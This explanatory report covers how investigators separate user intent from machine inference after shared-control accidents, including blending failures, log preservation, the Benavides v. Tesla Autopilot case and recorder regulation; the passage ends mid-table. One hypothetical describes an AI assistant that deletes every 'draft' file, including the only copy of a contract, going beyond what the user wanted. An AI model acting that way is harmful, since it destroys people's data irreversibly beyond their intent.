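# Telling User Intent from Machine Inference When a Shared-Control System Causes Harm

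## How shared control works and where harm can enter

In shared control, a person and a machine both shape the same action, at once or by turns. A prosthetic hand closes because its wearer tensed a forearm muscle and software matched the muscle signal to a grip. A car keeps its lane while the driver supervises. An AI assistant edits a folder of files because someone typed a request. *Shared Control/Autonomy*, by Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues, traces the term to the early 1970s and to NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, where engineers wanted people and computers to work together on space-station operations. When such a system injures someone or destroys something, an investigator has to find out whether the harm came from what the person wanted, how the machine interpreted it, or how the two were combined.

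Suppose a man is driving a powered wheelchair with a joystick along a hospital corridor, and a visitor is standing in the middle, looking at her phone. The chair has an obstacle-avoidance system that shares the steering with him. The chair rolls almost straight ahead and hits her shin. She says he drove into her. He says he was steering left to go around her. A technician reads the chair's log and finds that the obstacle-avoidance system had detected her and was steering right to go around her.

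All three can be telling the truth. The facts so far also fit other explanations. The man may have wanted to frighten her, his hand may have jerked, the software may have misread his push on the stick, or a light on the armrest may have led him to think the chair would stop by itself. There is no single answer to who did it until someone has checked each of these possibilities.

Argall's *Turning Assistive Machines into Assistive Robots* describes a laboratory wheelchair whose software projects the user's command forward in time. If the projected path runs into an obstacle, the software takes control step by step and gives it back as soon as it can.

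### What the reviews mean by shared control

Reviewers disagree about what counts as shared control. In *A Topology of Shared Control Systems*, Abbink, Carlson and colleagues (2018) require the person and the robot to act together in one loop of perceiving and acting, on a task that either could do alone under ideal circumstances. This excludes systems in which control passes back and forth. Hagenow and colleagues require only that a person gives input to an intelligent robot and the system combines the actions of both. This broader definition suits an accident inquiry better because harm can enter when control passes between the person and the robot.

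Researchers also disagree about terms. Selvaggio, Cognetti and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomy in Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, use "shared control" for systems in which a person sets the machine's share of control, and "shared autonomy" for those in which the machine adjusts its own share based on what it infers. Hagenow and colleagues use the two terms interchangeably. Whatever the system is called, an investigator needs to know whether the machine's share was constant or changing in the seconds before the harm.

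### From intent to action

*A Review of Intent Detection, Arbitration, and Communication Aspects of Shared Control* (Losey, McDonald and colleagues, 2018) divides shared control into intent detection, arbitration and feedback. It further divides detection into identifying, measuring and interpreting the intent. Adding the machine's own plan and the final movement gives a chain of seven links: intent, input, decoder estimate, machine plan, arbitration, movement and feedback.

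Intent is what the person wanted to bring about. If the man in the corridor wanted to hit the visitor, every later link may have worked perfectly, and the cause is harmful intent. Engineers use the word more narrowly. Losey and colleagues describe how the designer decides which aspect of the person counts as intent for a given device. It may be one grip from a fixed menu for a prosthetic hand, a short stretch of path for a motorised walker, or a force for an exoskeleton. The system cannot represent a wish that falls outside the designer's definition. So a log column headed "intent" holds an estimate in the designer's terms, and an investigator should not treat it as a record of what the person had in mind.

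Input is what the person physically or neurally supplied. A slip is an input that does not match the person's intent, such as pressing the accelerator when meaning to brake. Gopinath, Nejati Javaremi and Argall (2020), in *Customized Handling of Unintended Interface Operation in Assistive Robots*, modelled slips on a sip-and-puff switch, a straw through which people with severe paralysis drive a wheelchair by breath. Their model separates the breath the user meant to give from the breath the sensor measured, and includes an earlier step in which the user recalls which breath produces which command. So a user can go wrong by remembering the wrong breath or by producing the wrong one. Using four breaths (hard and soft sips, hard and soft puffs) for both movement and switching between modes makes errors more likely, as do fatigue, stress and saliva in the straw. The model counts equipment malfunction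 among the reasons for a mismatch, but an investigator has to treat it separately, because a faulty pressure sensor is not a slip by the person.

The decoder turns the input into an estimate of what the person wants. A misreading occurs when the input is adequate but the estimate does not match the intent. Some decoding rules are coarse. In *Blending of brain-machine interface and vision-guided autonomous robotics improves neuroprosthetic arm performance*, people moved a robotic arm with brain signals, and the system inferred that they wanted to grasp an object once the hand entered a cone-shaped zone 25 centimetres long in front of the object. A user reaching past a cup for a spoon could enter the cup's zone. Other decoders keep a list of candidate goals and pick the likeliest. *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (Belsare, Karimi and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm that draws its list from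 what its cameras detect. If the user's goal is not on the list, the decoder cannot identify it.

Decoders can also correct users' slips. In the sip-and-puff experiment, which had ten participants, the software blocked or replaced a breath if it classified the breath as unintended and its uncertainty was low. Participants finished sooner and reported less frustration. But the same mechanism can cause harm, because when the classification is wrong, the software discards a command the user intended.

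Most of these machines also compute a command of their own. Ezeh, Trautman and colleagues, in *Comparing shared control approaches for alternative interfaces*, built a simulated wheelchair whose planner scored each possible pair of forward and turning speeds on heading towards the goal, distance from obstacles, and pace. Some collisions remained in one version of the system. Ezeh and colleagues attributed them to bad plans from the machine, which modelled the chair poorly close to obstacles because the cells of its map were about as large as the clearance the chair needed in tight spots.

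The planner's goal in that experiment was a point one metre away in the direction of the user's command, so any error in reading the command carried over into the plan. It is easy to blame the planner for such an error afterwards. If the route would have been sound for the goal the decoder inferred, that suggests the decoder misread the command, and rewriting the planner would not fix the problem.

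Arbitration is the rule that decides how the person's command and the machine's own command are combined, or which of them prevails. The simplest common version is a weighted average, or linear blending, which Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Assistive Teleoperation*, wrote in essentially this form:

u = (1 − α)·u_human + α·u_machine

Here u_human is the person's command, u_machine is the command from the machine's planner, and u is the command sent to the motors. The blending weight α is the machine's share of control, ranging from 0, where the person has full control, to 1, where the machine does.

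In the corridor example, the man commands a left turn of 20 degrees per second (−20), the planner commands a right turn of 20 degrees per second (+20), and α is 0.5. The sum is 0.5 × (−20) + 0.5 × 20 = 0, so the chair goes straight into the visitor. Either command alone would have taken it past her, so this is a blending failure, in which the harm comes from the arbitration rule rather than from either command.

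Trautman (2015), in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*, pointed out that the weighted average of two safe trajectories can be unsafe. For example, a user can safely pass someone in a corridor on either side, but averaging the two routes can produce a collision. He attributed the problem to the machine choosing a single best route without regard to the user's before averaging the two. His alternative keeps several routes open and picks the one that is both safe and close to what the user seems to want.

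The combined command then reaches the motors. At this stage, a worn brake or a wet floor can cause harm unrelated to anyone's intent or to the machine's inference, and an ordinary mechanical inspection should reveal the cause.

The person's next input depends on what the machine seems to be doing. Some systems give feedback by pushing back on the steering wheel or the stick, so the person feels the machine's contribution. Others mix the two commands internally, and Abbink and colleagues point out that this hides the machine's activity unless the designer adds some other signal. Belsare and colleagues measured the effect of such signals with twenty-five people who used a joystick and a robot arm to shelve groceries and sort recycling. The inference and blending software stayed the same, and only the feedback changed. There was either no feedback, a picture or a spoken message, and the pictures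 and messages came in brief and detailed forms. Every kind of feedback increased the share of time in which the robot's inferred goal matched the person's real one and reduced how often the inferred goal switched.

The same decoder misread people less when they could see or hear what it had inferred, so a missing display can be part of the cause of a misreading. The experiment did not test misleading feedback, such as a light that shows obstacle avoidance as active after it has switched off. Misleading feedback would probably be worse than none, since it gives the person a reason to do nothing.

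Harm can also come from a shared omission, in which neither the person nor the machine acts, although each could. Suppose the man sees the visitor and waits for the chair to brake, while the software detects her too but leaves low-speed braking to the user. If the chair hits her, no command in the log will look wrong.

### Blending, turn-taking and delegation

The chain depends on how the person and the machine divide the work. Hagenow and colleagues sorted 195 robotics papers from 2020 to 2024 into overlapping categories. In 32 papers the system blended inputs from the person and the machine, in 12 the two passed control back and forth, and in 14 the person supervised.

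Continuous blending is typical of assistive arms and smart wheelchairs. The user and the machine both act all the time, and designers must choose how α changes. In the wheelchair simulator of Ezeh and colleagues, α rose towards 1 as the chair neared an obstacle. Dragan and Srinivasa argued that α should depend on how good the machine's prediction is, and found that people preferred strong assistance on very hard tasks and weak assistance when the robot had guessed wrong. *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (2026) divides authority according to entropy, a measure of how widely the machine's belief is spread over the possible goals. *SAPS* (2026) does not infer intent, so an investigator would have no goal estimate to check. It combines the operator's command directly with that of a pretrained robot model, and one of its rules weights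 the two by how closely their directions agree.

A rule that raises α near obstacles passes through the middle values, where the corridor collision happened, as it moves from the person's route to the machine's. How much this matters in practice is less clear than the algebra suggests. Ten able-bodied people completed all the simulator trials. With the sip-and-puff switch, they averaged 29 collisions without assistance and 9.4 with linear blending. With switches in the headrest, they averaged 8.6 and 1.3. Trautman's alternative did better than linear blending with the sip-and-puff switch (5.4) and slightly worse with the headrest switches (2.2), and results varied widely between participants. Linear blending does not guarantee safety, but it prevented far more collisions in that simulator than it can have caused, so its presence in a device is not evidence of fault.

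Selvaggio and colleagues write the same formula with α as the human's share rather than the machine's, and Argall also lowers α to give the machine more control. A logged value of 0.9 can therefore mean that either the machine or the person had almost all the control, and an investigator can tell which only from the documentation for that software version.

In driver assistance, the driver and the system usually take turns controlling the car. Abbink and colleagues cite Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, two early researchers on remote control, who called this trading control and distinguished it from sharing control, in which people and computers are active at the same time. Adaptive cruise control is the standard example of trading. The car follows the vehicle in front at a distance the driver sets, but the driver must take over when a sharp bend hides that vehicle, bad weather degrades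 the sensor, or the gap closes faster than the system can brake. In one road test that Abbink and colleagues describe, drivers had to switch the system off and on again whenever speed fell below 40 miles per hour, and had to brake themselves when the car needed to decelerate at more than 2.5 metres per second squared.

*Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* (2019) treats switching mathematically as the special case of blending in which one side gets all the weight. With switching, the investigator asks who had control at a given second and whether the other side knew, rather than how much each side contributed. A handover is the passing of control in either direction. An override is an input by which the person displaces the machine's command, such as a firm press on the brake. Shared omissions are a particular risk with switching because a driver who has handed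 over the pedals is still supposed to watch the road.

Delegation by instruction covers AI assistants, but the idea is older. In the supervisory control that William Ferrell and Sheridan proposed in the 1960s, an operator issues high-level commands, such as goals, and a lower-level automatic routine works out the rest. Only 4 of the 195 papers in the robotics survey, all from 2023 or 2024, used language as an input, but it is the normal input for an AI assistant. Someone writes "clear the old drafts off the shared drive", and the software chooses the files and deletes them. The person may contribute only that one sentence. There is no α to look up, and arbitration consists of permissions, confirmation prompts and the chance to interrupt.

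### Levels of intent

People want things at several levels at once. Abbink and colleagues divide driving into four levels: strategic planning, tactical decisions such as changing lane, operational control such as keeping the lane, and muscular execution. Three levels are usually enough for tracing harm. The goal is the outcome the person was after, the immediate act is the step they wanted at that moment, and the literal command is their input taken at face value.

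In the corridor, the man's goal was to reach the lift, his immediate act was to pass the visitor on the left, and his literal command was a stick position. If the obstacle avoidance had prevailed and taken him past her on the right, it would have served his goal but defeated his immediate act. He might not have minded, unless he was turning left to speak to a nurse, which the chair had no means of knowing. The sip-and-puff software defeats the literal command to serve the immediate act. An AI assistant that deletes every file with "draft" in its name, including the only copy of a contract, obeys the literal command at the expense of the user's goal.

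A prosthetic hand can split the levels too. Losey and colleagues describe designs in which the wearer chooses the grip through muscle signals while the hand adjusts its own force to keep objects from slipping. This helps someone carry a cup, but it could hinder them if the cup turns out to be scalding and they want to let go.

"The system did what the user wanted" is therefore an incomplete statement unless the level is specified. Evidence for the upper levels is also harder to get. *Robot Trajectron V2* (2025) notes that some users, such as people working through a brain interface, find it difficult or impossible to state their goal, so the machine has to infer it. After an accident, the investigator may have to infer it too.

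### The order of questions

The definitions above impose a rough order on an investigator's questions. The investigator must know what the person wanted and what input they gave before calling an estimate a misreading, and whether each command was safe alone before blaming the blending. An event may involve more than one fault, so an investigator who finds one should keep looking.

1. What records exist, and how soon will the device overwrite them?
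2. Which arrangement was in force at the moment of harm, and how much control did each side have?
3. What did the person want, at the level of the goal, the immediate act and the literal command?
4. Did the input match that intent, or was there a slip?
5. Given an adequate input, did the decoder's estimate match the intent?
6. Was the machine's own command safe, and was it at least right for the goal the decoder had inferred?
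7. Would either command alone have avoided the harm? This takes a counterfactual test, a comparison with what would have happened had one element been different.
8. What could the person see, hear or feel of the machine's activity, and could either side still have prevented the harm?
9. Who bears moral or legal responsibility, given the answers to the rest?

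## Securing the records before they are lost

The records of a shared-control accident can disappear quickly. A wheelchair controller with little memory may overwrite its record of a corridor collision by the end of the afternoon, a prosthetic hand may recalibrate overnight, and some cars mark their own copy of the crash data for deletion once a server confirms receipt. Investigators have to copy records before anyone knows which part of the system failed, so they need to copy them from every part.

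### The minimum record

| What to keep | What nobody can establish without it |
|---|---|
| Raw input: stick position, pedal travel, muscle or neural signal, typed text | Whether the person slipped or the decoder misread them |
| Decoder estimate, with its confidence | Which goal the system was serving, and whether it acted on little more than a guess |
| Machine's own command | Whether the machine's plan was safe by itself |
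| Blending weight or mode | Who had control at the moment of harm, and how much |
| Final command sent to the motors | Whether the fault lay in the combination or in the brakes, motors and floor |
| Feedback shown to the person | Whether the person had reason to think the machine would act |
| Software version and decoder parameters as they stood | Whether a replay reproduces the event |
| One clock for all of the above | What came first |

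If the wheelchair's log holds only the final command, a turn of zero, investigators can't tell whether the cause was a jerking hand, a misreading or a blending failure. If the log also holds the stick position, the planner's command and the blending weight, they can identify a blending failure. The armrest light needs its own entry, because motor commands don't show what the man believed the chair would do.

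Raw input takes the most storage, but it can preserve evidence that a filtered version loses. If a filter removes a burst of muscle activity before it reaches the decoder, anyone reading only the filtered log would conclude that the wearer did nothing.

The decoder's confidence in its estimate helps investigators locate the fault. Suppose a prosthetic hand closes on a child's fingers after its decoder gave "close" 51 per cent and "open" 49 per cent. The estimate was wrong, but a rule that lets the hand act on so narrow a margin is at least as likely to be at fault as the decoder. If the decoder had given "close" 99 per cent, the fault would more likely lie in the decoder or the signal it received.

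### Putting the logs on one clock

The stick, the obstacle sensor and the hospital's security camera may each have its own clock. Two clocks can differ by a fixed offset, run at different rates, or both. A quartz crystal that is off by 50 parts per million gains or loses 0.18 seconds an hour, or 4.3 seconds a day.

An investigator can correct for both errors by finding two events that appear in both records, and fitting a straight line:

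t_camera = a + b·t_chair

Suppose the chair starts moving at 10.00 seconds in its own log and 12.40 on the camera, and the collision occurs at 610.00 in the log and 612.43 on the camera. Then the ratio of the clock rates, b, is 600.03 / 600, or 1.00005, and the offset, a, is 2.40 seconds. A stick movement logged at 400.00 therefore corresponds to 402.42 on the camera. A single shared event would give the offset but not the drift.

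A timeline built from several records can be no more precise than the least precise of them. A camera running at 25 frames a second has a gap of 0.04 seconds between pictures. A log with one entry per second cannot show whether the man moved the stick 0.3 seconds before the planner began its turn or 0.3 seconds after. Timestamps can also mislead, because some mark when a sensor took a reading and others mark when the computer saved it, which may be later if the computer was busy. The investigator should work out the remaining uncertainty and not claim to know the order of events closer together than that.

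### Copying a decoder before it changes

Some decoders keep updating their parameters as the user's signals change. Muscle signals change with sweat, fatigue and the fit of the socket, and neural signals change as electrodes shift. A decoder that updates after an accident is no longer the version that was running at the time.

Suppose a prosthetic hand closes when a muscle signal, multiplied by a learned weight, exceeds 1.0. During the accident the signal is 2.0 and the weight is 0.55, so the product is 1.10 and the hand closes. Overnight the software lowers the weight to 0.45. An investigator who replays the same signal the next day gets 0.90, and the hand stays open. The investigator may wrongly conclude that a motor failed or that someone tampered with the log. The software may even have used data from the accident to make the update.

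Investigators can preserve the parameters a decoder used during an incident by copying them the same evening if it recalibrates once a day. But a decoder that adapts every few seconds will already have overwritten them, and investigators can recover them only if the device saved its parameters at intervals and recorded every later update in order. AI assistants pose a similar problem when a provider replaces the model but keeps the product name.

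### The Key Largo crash

*Benavides v. Tesla* is the fullest public example of a dispute over such records. Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida set out the facts, most of them undisputed, in her *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025).

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Card Sound Road, a mostly unlit two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida. He had switched on Autopilot, Tesla's combination of adaptive cruise control and automatic steering, which was limited to 45 miles per hour on that kind of road. McGee pressed the accelerator and took the car to 62. Then he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Benavides Leon died, and Angulo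 was severely injured.

McGee never pressed the pedal more than 20 per cent, and at that level Autopilot stayed engaged and kept steering. The two sides disagreed about whether his press had also disabled the speed control and the automatic emergency brake. The car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but gave no audible warning and did not brake. In a later crash in Katy, Texas, the driver pressed the pedal fully, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

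About 66 seconds before impact, a message on the display warned McGee that the cruise control would not brake while he was overriding it. Autopilot aborted 1.65 seconds before impact and recorded no cause. The order is inconsistent about later alerts. One footnote describes a visual alert accompanying the abort, while another reports no alerts after the cruise control message.

McGee told officers, "I dropped my phone and looked down and I ran the stop sign." He later testified that watching for signs was his job and not the car's, but also that he had thought a car on Autopilot would stop for a parked car and had relied on it to do so. In the three months he had owned the car, he had collected 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving, and he often responded by pulling over, shifting into Park and back, and resuming Autopilot. Nobody suggested that he wanted to hit anyone. He had pressed the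 accelerator, but the crash was also a shared omission because neither he nor the car braked.

At 62 miles per hour a car covers about 91 feet a second, which turns the distances in the evidence into approximate times.

| Event | Distance from impact | Time left |
|---|---|---|
| Junction visible to an attentive driver | at least 1,000 ft | 11 s |
| Radar detects the Tahoe, according to the plaintiffs | over 350 ft | 3.8 s |
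| Vehicle detected in the reconstructed video | 170 ft | 1.9 s |
| Autopilot aborts | 150 ft | 1.65 s |
| Pedestrian detected in the reconstructed video | 116 ft | 1.3 s |

A hard stop from that speed, at 0.8 times the acceleration of gravity, takes about 160 feet. Braking at 350 feet would have stopped the car with room to spare. Braking at 170 feet, after a delay of 0.3 seconds, would have reduced the collision speed to about 20 miles per hour. So what the car had detected, and when, mattered a good deal. These distances don't show that the emergency brake malfunctioned, and Alan Moore, the plaintiffs' own expert, never gave a firm opinion that it should have triggered.

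### The missing snapshot

After a crash, a Tesla's computer compresses the relevant data into a file that Tesla calls a snapshot and sends it to the company. Tesla can turn the snapshot into an annotated video of what the car's systems detected and commanded. Bloom's court order, *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), traces the history of one such snapshot.

The plaintiffs, Angulo and Benavides Leon's estate, began asking for the crash data and video in May 2023. Tesla found camera footage and diagnostic logs on its servers but no snapshot. It normally indexes snapshots by the ID number of the car's Autopilot computer and by a trip number. Tesla searched by each number and found nothing, so it concluded that the car had never sent the file. In May 2024, it told the court that it had no more log data to produce.

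That August the plaintiffs obtained the car's two computers from the Florida Highway Patrol. After a joint inspection in October, their experts recovered the whole snapshot and evidence that the car had sent it to Tesla after the crash. Tesla then admitted that it had held the data from the start.

Thadani and Siddiqui reported in the *Washington Post* article *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that Tesla's server acknowledged the upload within moments, and that the car then "unlinked" its own copy, marking it for deletion. About two months after the crash, a Highway Patrol investigator took both computers to a Tesla service centre, where a technician told him that the data was corrupted. The technician attested that he had never powered on the Autopilot computer. Tesla withdrew that testimony after finding evidence against it, and acknowledged that the computer had transmitted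 data at the time of the visit.

Switching on such a unit is dangerous because, as Moore explained, it starts automatic processes, which can include software updates, in the same storage that holds the deleted file. Tesla proposed powering the computer on to see what it held, but a hacker advising the plaintiffs, known online as greentheonly, objected. The two sides eventually agreed on terms for him to access the data himself. He worked from a forensic copy and found what he was looking for within minutes.

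The same caution applies to other devices. If a unit is off, it should stay off until a specialist has copied its storage. If it is running, the investigator should disconnect it from the network, then copy its working memory before cutting the power, since an adaptive decoder may keep its current parameters only there. Investigators cannot switch off an implant that someone depends on, so its manufacturer has to provide a way to read it without changing it. A demand for the server copy should request a search under every identifier the company uses, along with the device's own log of what it sent, which in the Tesla case showed that the search had failed.

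The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding the file and trying to destroy it. They asked for a default judgment or, failing that, a ruling that Autopilot was defective. Bloom refused both. She was "not persuaded that Tesla willfully withheld information or deliberately attempted to destroy evidence," and found that the delay occurred because Tesla had negligently failed to locate and produce the data. She ordered Tesla to pay the plaintiffs' related fees and costs, and noted that the plaintiffs had the evidence well before trial.

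She found that the evidence of bad faith did not meet an exceptionally high standard, which leaves some of the history unexplained. According to Thadani and Siddiqui, an engineer and manager on the Autopilot team testified that someone at Tesla had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the copy in the company's central database. The reported testimony includes neither a name nor a motive.

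Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the trial judge sanctioned Tesla in October 2025 for "willful" violations over the recovered crash data. Bloom, the federal judge in the case, issued her sanctions order in April 2025, and the article has apparently confused it with a harsher one from another suit. The description matches an order by Michael Robinson, a Florida state judge, which is quoted in CleanTechnica's *Florida Judge Sanctions Tesla For Discovery Violations In Wrongful Death Lawsuit*. On 23 October 2025, Robinson found that Tesla had acted "willfully or with contumacious and deliberate disregard" of his orders to produce vehicle test documents. That suit concerns a 2021 crash near Coral Gables that killed Nicholas Garcia and Jazmin Alcala.

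### Verdict and appeal

Tesla argued that the driver, McGee, who admitted not watching the road, was the only cause of the crash. Judge Bloom let the case go to trial in June 2025. She held that McGee's admission did not automatically make him solely responsible, particularly since he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision (Stempel, 2025, *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*). She dismissed the claims of manufacturing defect and negligent misrepresentation but kept those of defective design and failure to warn.

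The plaintiffs criticised three design choices. Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads where its own manual advised against it, checked attention through the steering wheel rather than with a camera, and designed the emergency brake to react only to objects in the car's lane. Tesla (2025) replied in its post-trial motion that no car in 2019 could have prevented the crash, and that none would have stopped while its driver was pressing the accelerator.

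The harder dispute was over whether McGee would have reached for his phone if he had been driving without Autopilot. Mary Cummings, an expert for the plaintiffs, conceded that any answer would be speculative. The snapshot could not help answer the question because it recorded what the car detected. The plaintiffs used the resulting video to argue that the car had failed to warn McGee, and Tesla used it to argue that he had time to react.

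In August 2025 the jury assigned 67 per cent of the responsibility to McGee, who had settled separately and was not a defendant, and 33 per cent to Tesla. It set compensatory damages at about $129 million, of which Tesla owed roughly $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla.

The missing data may have raised that figure. Tesla complained that the plaintiffs had spent much of the trial on an alleged cover-up. Bloom ruled the alleged cover-up irrelevant to punitive damages, but she let the plaintiffs argue in closing that it showed consciousness of guilt. Cummings told the press afterwards that she thought the jury had awarded punitive damages because of a cover-up. She was not on the jury, so this is weak evidence of its reasoning. Still, a company that cannot find its own records takes a risk with a jury, even when the records favour it.

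Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. In July, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and three other trade groups urged reversal, arguing that McGee had overridden every safety feature in the car (*Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America*, 2026). Electrek reported that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia had also asked the court to throw out the judgment or, failing that, to cap punitive damages at a little under $130 million, three times Tesla's share of compensation. The appeal was still pending in August 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026).

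### The ethical black box

The snapshot existed because Tesla had chosen to record one. In 2017, Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that all robots should carry an "ethical black box", the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder. *What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Winkle, Jirotka and colleagues, 2020) sketches one for a robot that helps an elderly woman at home. It would probably keep video, voice recordings, data from sensors around the house and the robot's internal state, including its operating mode and its estimate of how the woman was doing. That last item, a decoder estimate, would help an investigator determine whether the robot failed to notice her fall or noticed it and failed to call for help.

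*An 'Ethical Black Box', Learning From Disagreement in Shared Control Systems* adapts the idea to wheelchairs. The proposed recorder saves the surrounding sensor data whenever the user and the algorithm disagree, even if no accident results, or whenever a collision threatens. Investigators can then judge whether the algorithm took control without justification. Ordinary accident reports miss this harm, since a chair that keeps overruling its user may never hit anything. In the corridor, the opposite steering commands would presumably have triggered the recorder. If the user and the algorithm both fail to act, there is no disagreement to detect, so recording would depend on the collision trigger.

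*A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of a black box with actors. In February 2024, volunteers at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory played warehouse staff. One wore a powered exoskeleton that responds to muscle signals and helps its wearer lift. In the story, the wearer, Paul, scuffles with a colleague, Mike, who falls and hurts his back. Mike says Paul pushed him with the suit's added strength, and Paul denies it. Paul then returns to work alone, a box falls on his face, and his colleagues find him unconscious. The organisers had secretly planned a power cut to the suit.

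Two volunteer investigators, who did not know the script, inspected the scene, interviewed everyone and read the log. The log recorded 12 values every second, covering muscle signals, the resulting decisions to move, and the position, torque and temperature of each elbow. But the muscle-sensor data was lost because of a fault that day.

In the second accident, every value in the log dropped to zero when Paul fell, and the investigators concluded with high confidence that the suit had lost power. They were less sure about the scuffle. The log showed no arm movement at the time, which was some evidence that Paul had not pushed Mike, but without the muscle signals they could not tell whether he had pushed him or Mike had tripped. The log held only one reading per second, so it could have missed a quick shove. Even a complete muscle record might not have distinguished a push from Paul's attempt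 to keep his balance.

Treating a row of zeros as ambiguous is safer, because it could equally come from a power loss or a broken recorder. Winfield and colleagues call the zeros unambiguous evidence of a power loss, but they also report that the investigators wanted a "heartbeat" entry, a regular signal that the robot is on and working, to tell the two causes apart. The finding of a power loss held up here partly because the organisers knew they had cut the power. A real investigator would have needed to test the recorder.

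The investigators also wished they had read the log before the interviews so they could have asked sharper questions. They saw a danger in reading it first, though, because a log is persuasive but incomplete.

### What the law makes devices record

US rules do not require a car to have an event data recorder. If the manufacturer fits one, Part 563 of the federal vehicle regulations lists the data it must store, including speed, throttle and braking. Traditionally, the recording had to cover the five seconds before a crash, at two readings a second. In December 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road-safety regulator, extended this to 20 seconds at ten readings a second, with compliance due to begin in September 2027. Both periods are too short to include the warning McGee received 66 seconds before impact.

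After two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise system, the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, sent letters in April 2026 urging the regulator to amend Part 563 to require more data (NTSB, 2026). All new cars that can steer and control their speed under a driver's supervision would have to record whether each assistance system was available, whether it was engaged or had blocked an attempt to engage it, what alerts the driver received, and any faults. The cars would also have to notify their manufacturer automatically of serious crashes. The board had asked for data on automated control systems in 2017, and it closed those requests in 2026, marking them "Unacceptable Action".

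An entry for system availability might have settled the argument in *Benavides* over whether the accelerator had disabled the emergency brake. But the recommended minimum does not include what the cameras and radar detected, so the plaintiffs would still have needed the snapshot.

The European Union has required recorders in new car models since July 2022 and in all new cars since July 2024. They store speed, braking and the status of safety systems. UN Regulation 160 sets their technical standard, and UN Regulation 157 requires a separate log for automated lane-keeping systems that drive without constant supervision. That log records when the system switched on or off, when it prompted the driver to take over and when the driver overrode it. China has required recorders in new passenger cars since 2022, and a further standard for automated driving took effect in January 2026. The most detailed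 handover logs are therefore compulsory for cars that drive themselves for a time, but it is harder to tell who did what with driver assistance, where the driver and the system act at the same time.

A US medical device manufacturer must normally report a death or serious injury within 30 days of learning of it. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, a manufacturer investigating an incident must inform the authorities before altering the device in a way that could affect later analysis of the cause. Neither regime specifies which signals a device must store, so neither requires a prosthetic hand or a brain interface to keep its decoder estimates. Implanted defibrillators show that keeping such records is feasible. They commonly store the heart signal around an episode, the device's classification of the episode and the treatment delivered, so a cardiologist can check afterwards whether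 a shock was warranted.

For AI assistants, which records survive depends mostly on the developer's design and the customer's retention settings. The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to log events automatically and the logs to be kept for at least six months, but these duties do not yet apply. Even when they do, an assistant that tidies a shared drive would not normally count as high-risk.

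### What the records cost in privacy

A log that could clear a user of blame can also reveal private information about them. Raw neural recordings are the most sensitive, because nobody can predict what a better decoder will extract from them in ten years, and a person cannot change their brain signals the way they could change a stolen password. California and Colorado added neural data to the sensitive categories in their privacy laws in 2024.

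Storage limits and privacy both favor keeping less of the raw signal. An implant with 256 electrodes, each sampled 30,000 times a second at two bytes a sample, produces about 55 gigabytes an hour. Counts of nerve-cell firings in 20-millisecond intervals, a common input to decoders, take up about 46 megabytes an hour at one byte per count. A sensible compromise is to keep the counts, estimates and commands for some weeks and to overwrite the raw signal every few minutes unless something triggers a save, such as a collision, a sharp disagreement or a button the user can press. This works badly for delayed harm. If a speech interface sends a message its user never intended and the harm appears a week later, the raw signal will be gone, and investigators will have to rely on the counts.

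Who holds the data matters as much as how long it lasts. In *Benavides*, the company being sued had the only copy that was easy to use. Under the US Driver Privacy Act of 2015, the data in a car's event recorder belongs to the owner or lessee, with exceptions for court orders and federal safety investigations, but the Act does not cover everything a manufacturer collects on its servers. The EU goes further and requires recorder data to be anonymised and available to authorities only for accident research and analysis. This protects drivers but makes the data less useful for deciding an individual claim. An encrypted copy on the device, which a court could order opened, would give both sides access without leaving either in sole control of the data.

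For driver cameras, only the few seconds of video around a crash are worth keeping. Storing just a label, "eyes on road" or "eyes off road", would be far less intrusive, but that label is itself a machine's inference. NTSB has asked for systems that can tell a glance at the road from a glance at a phone held in the same line of sight, and if the label is wrong, only the video can correct it.

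## Establishing what the person intended

Even a complete set of records doesn't show what the person wanted. The wheelchair's log might show that the man in the corridor held his joystick to the left for two seconds. He could have been steering around the visitor or turning to speak to a nurse, or a spasm could have pulled his arm. The stick position would be the same in all three cases, so an investigator needs other evidence to tell them apart.

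Researchers who test brain interfaces have the same problem, and they usually get around it by assigning the intent themselves. They tell a participant to imagine closing the left hand, then count the decoder as correct if it outputs "left". Hougaard notes in *Modulating Perceived Control and Frustration with Fabricated Input in a Brain-Computer Interface* that a brain interface otherwise gives no access to what the user was attempting. In one workaround, participants wore a headband that recorded brain activity and believed they were controlling a brain interface by blinking, while an eye tracker captured the blinks. After an accident, investigators have no assigned intent to compare with the decoder's output, and they rarely have data from a second instrument.

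### Ranking the evidence

The best evidence of intent is evidence that the suspected system could not have influenced. The table ranks the usual kinds of evidence from most to least independent of that system.

| Evidence | How the system could have affected it | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Plans and messages from before the event | Hardly at all, unless the system suggested the plan | The goal |
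| Gaze and posture, from an outside camera or a witness | A little, since people look at a machine that moves unexpectedly | The immediate act |
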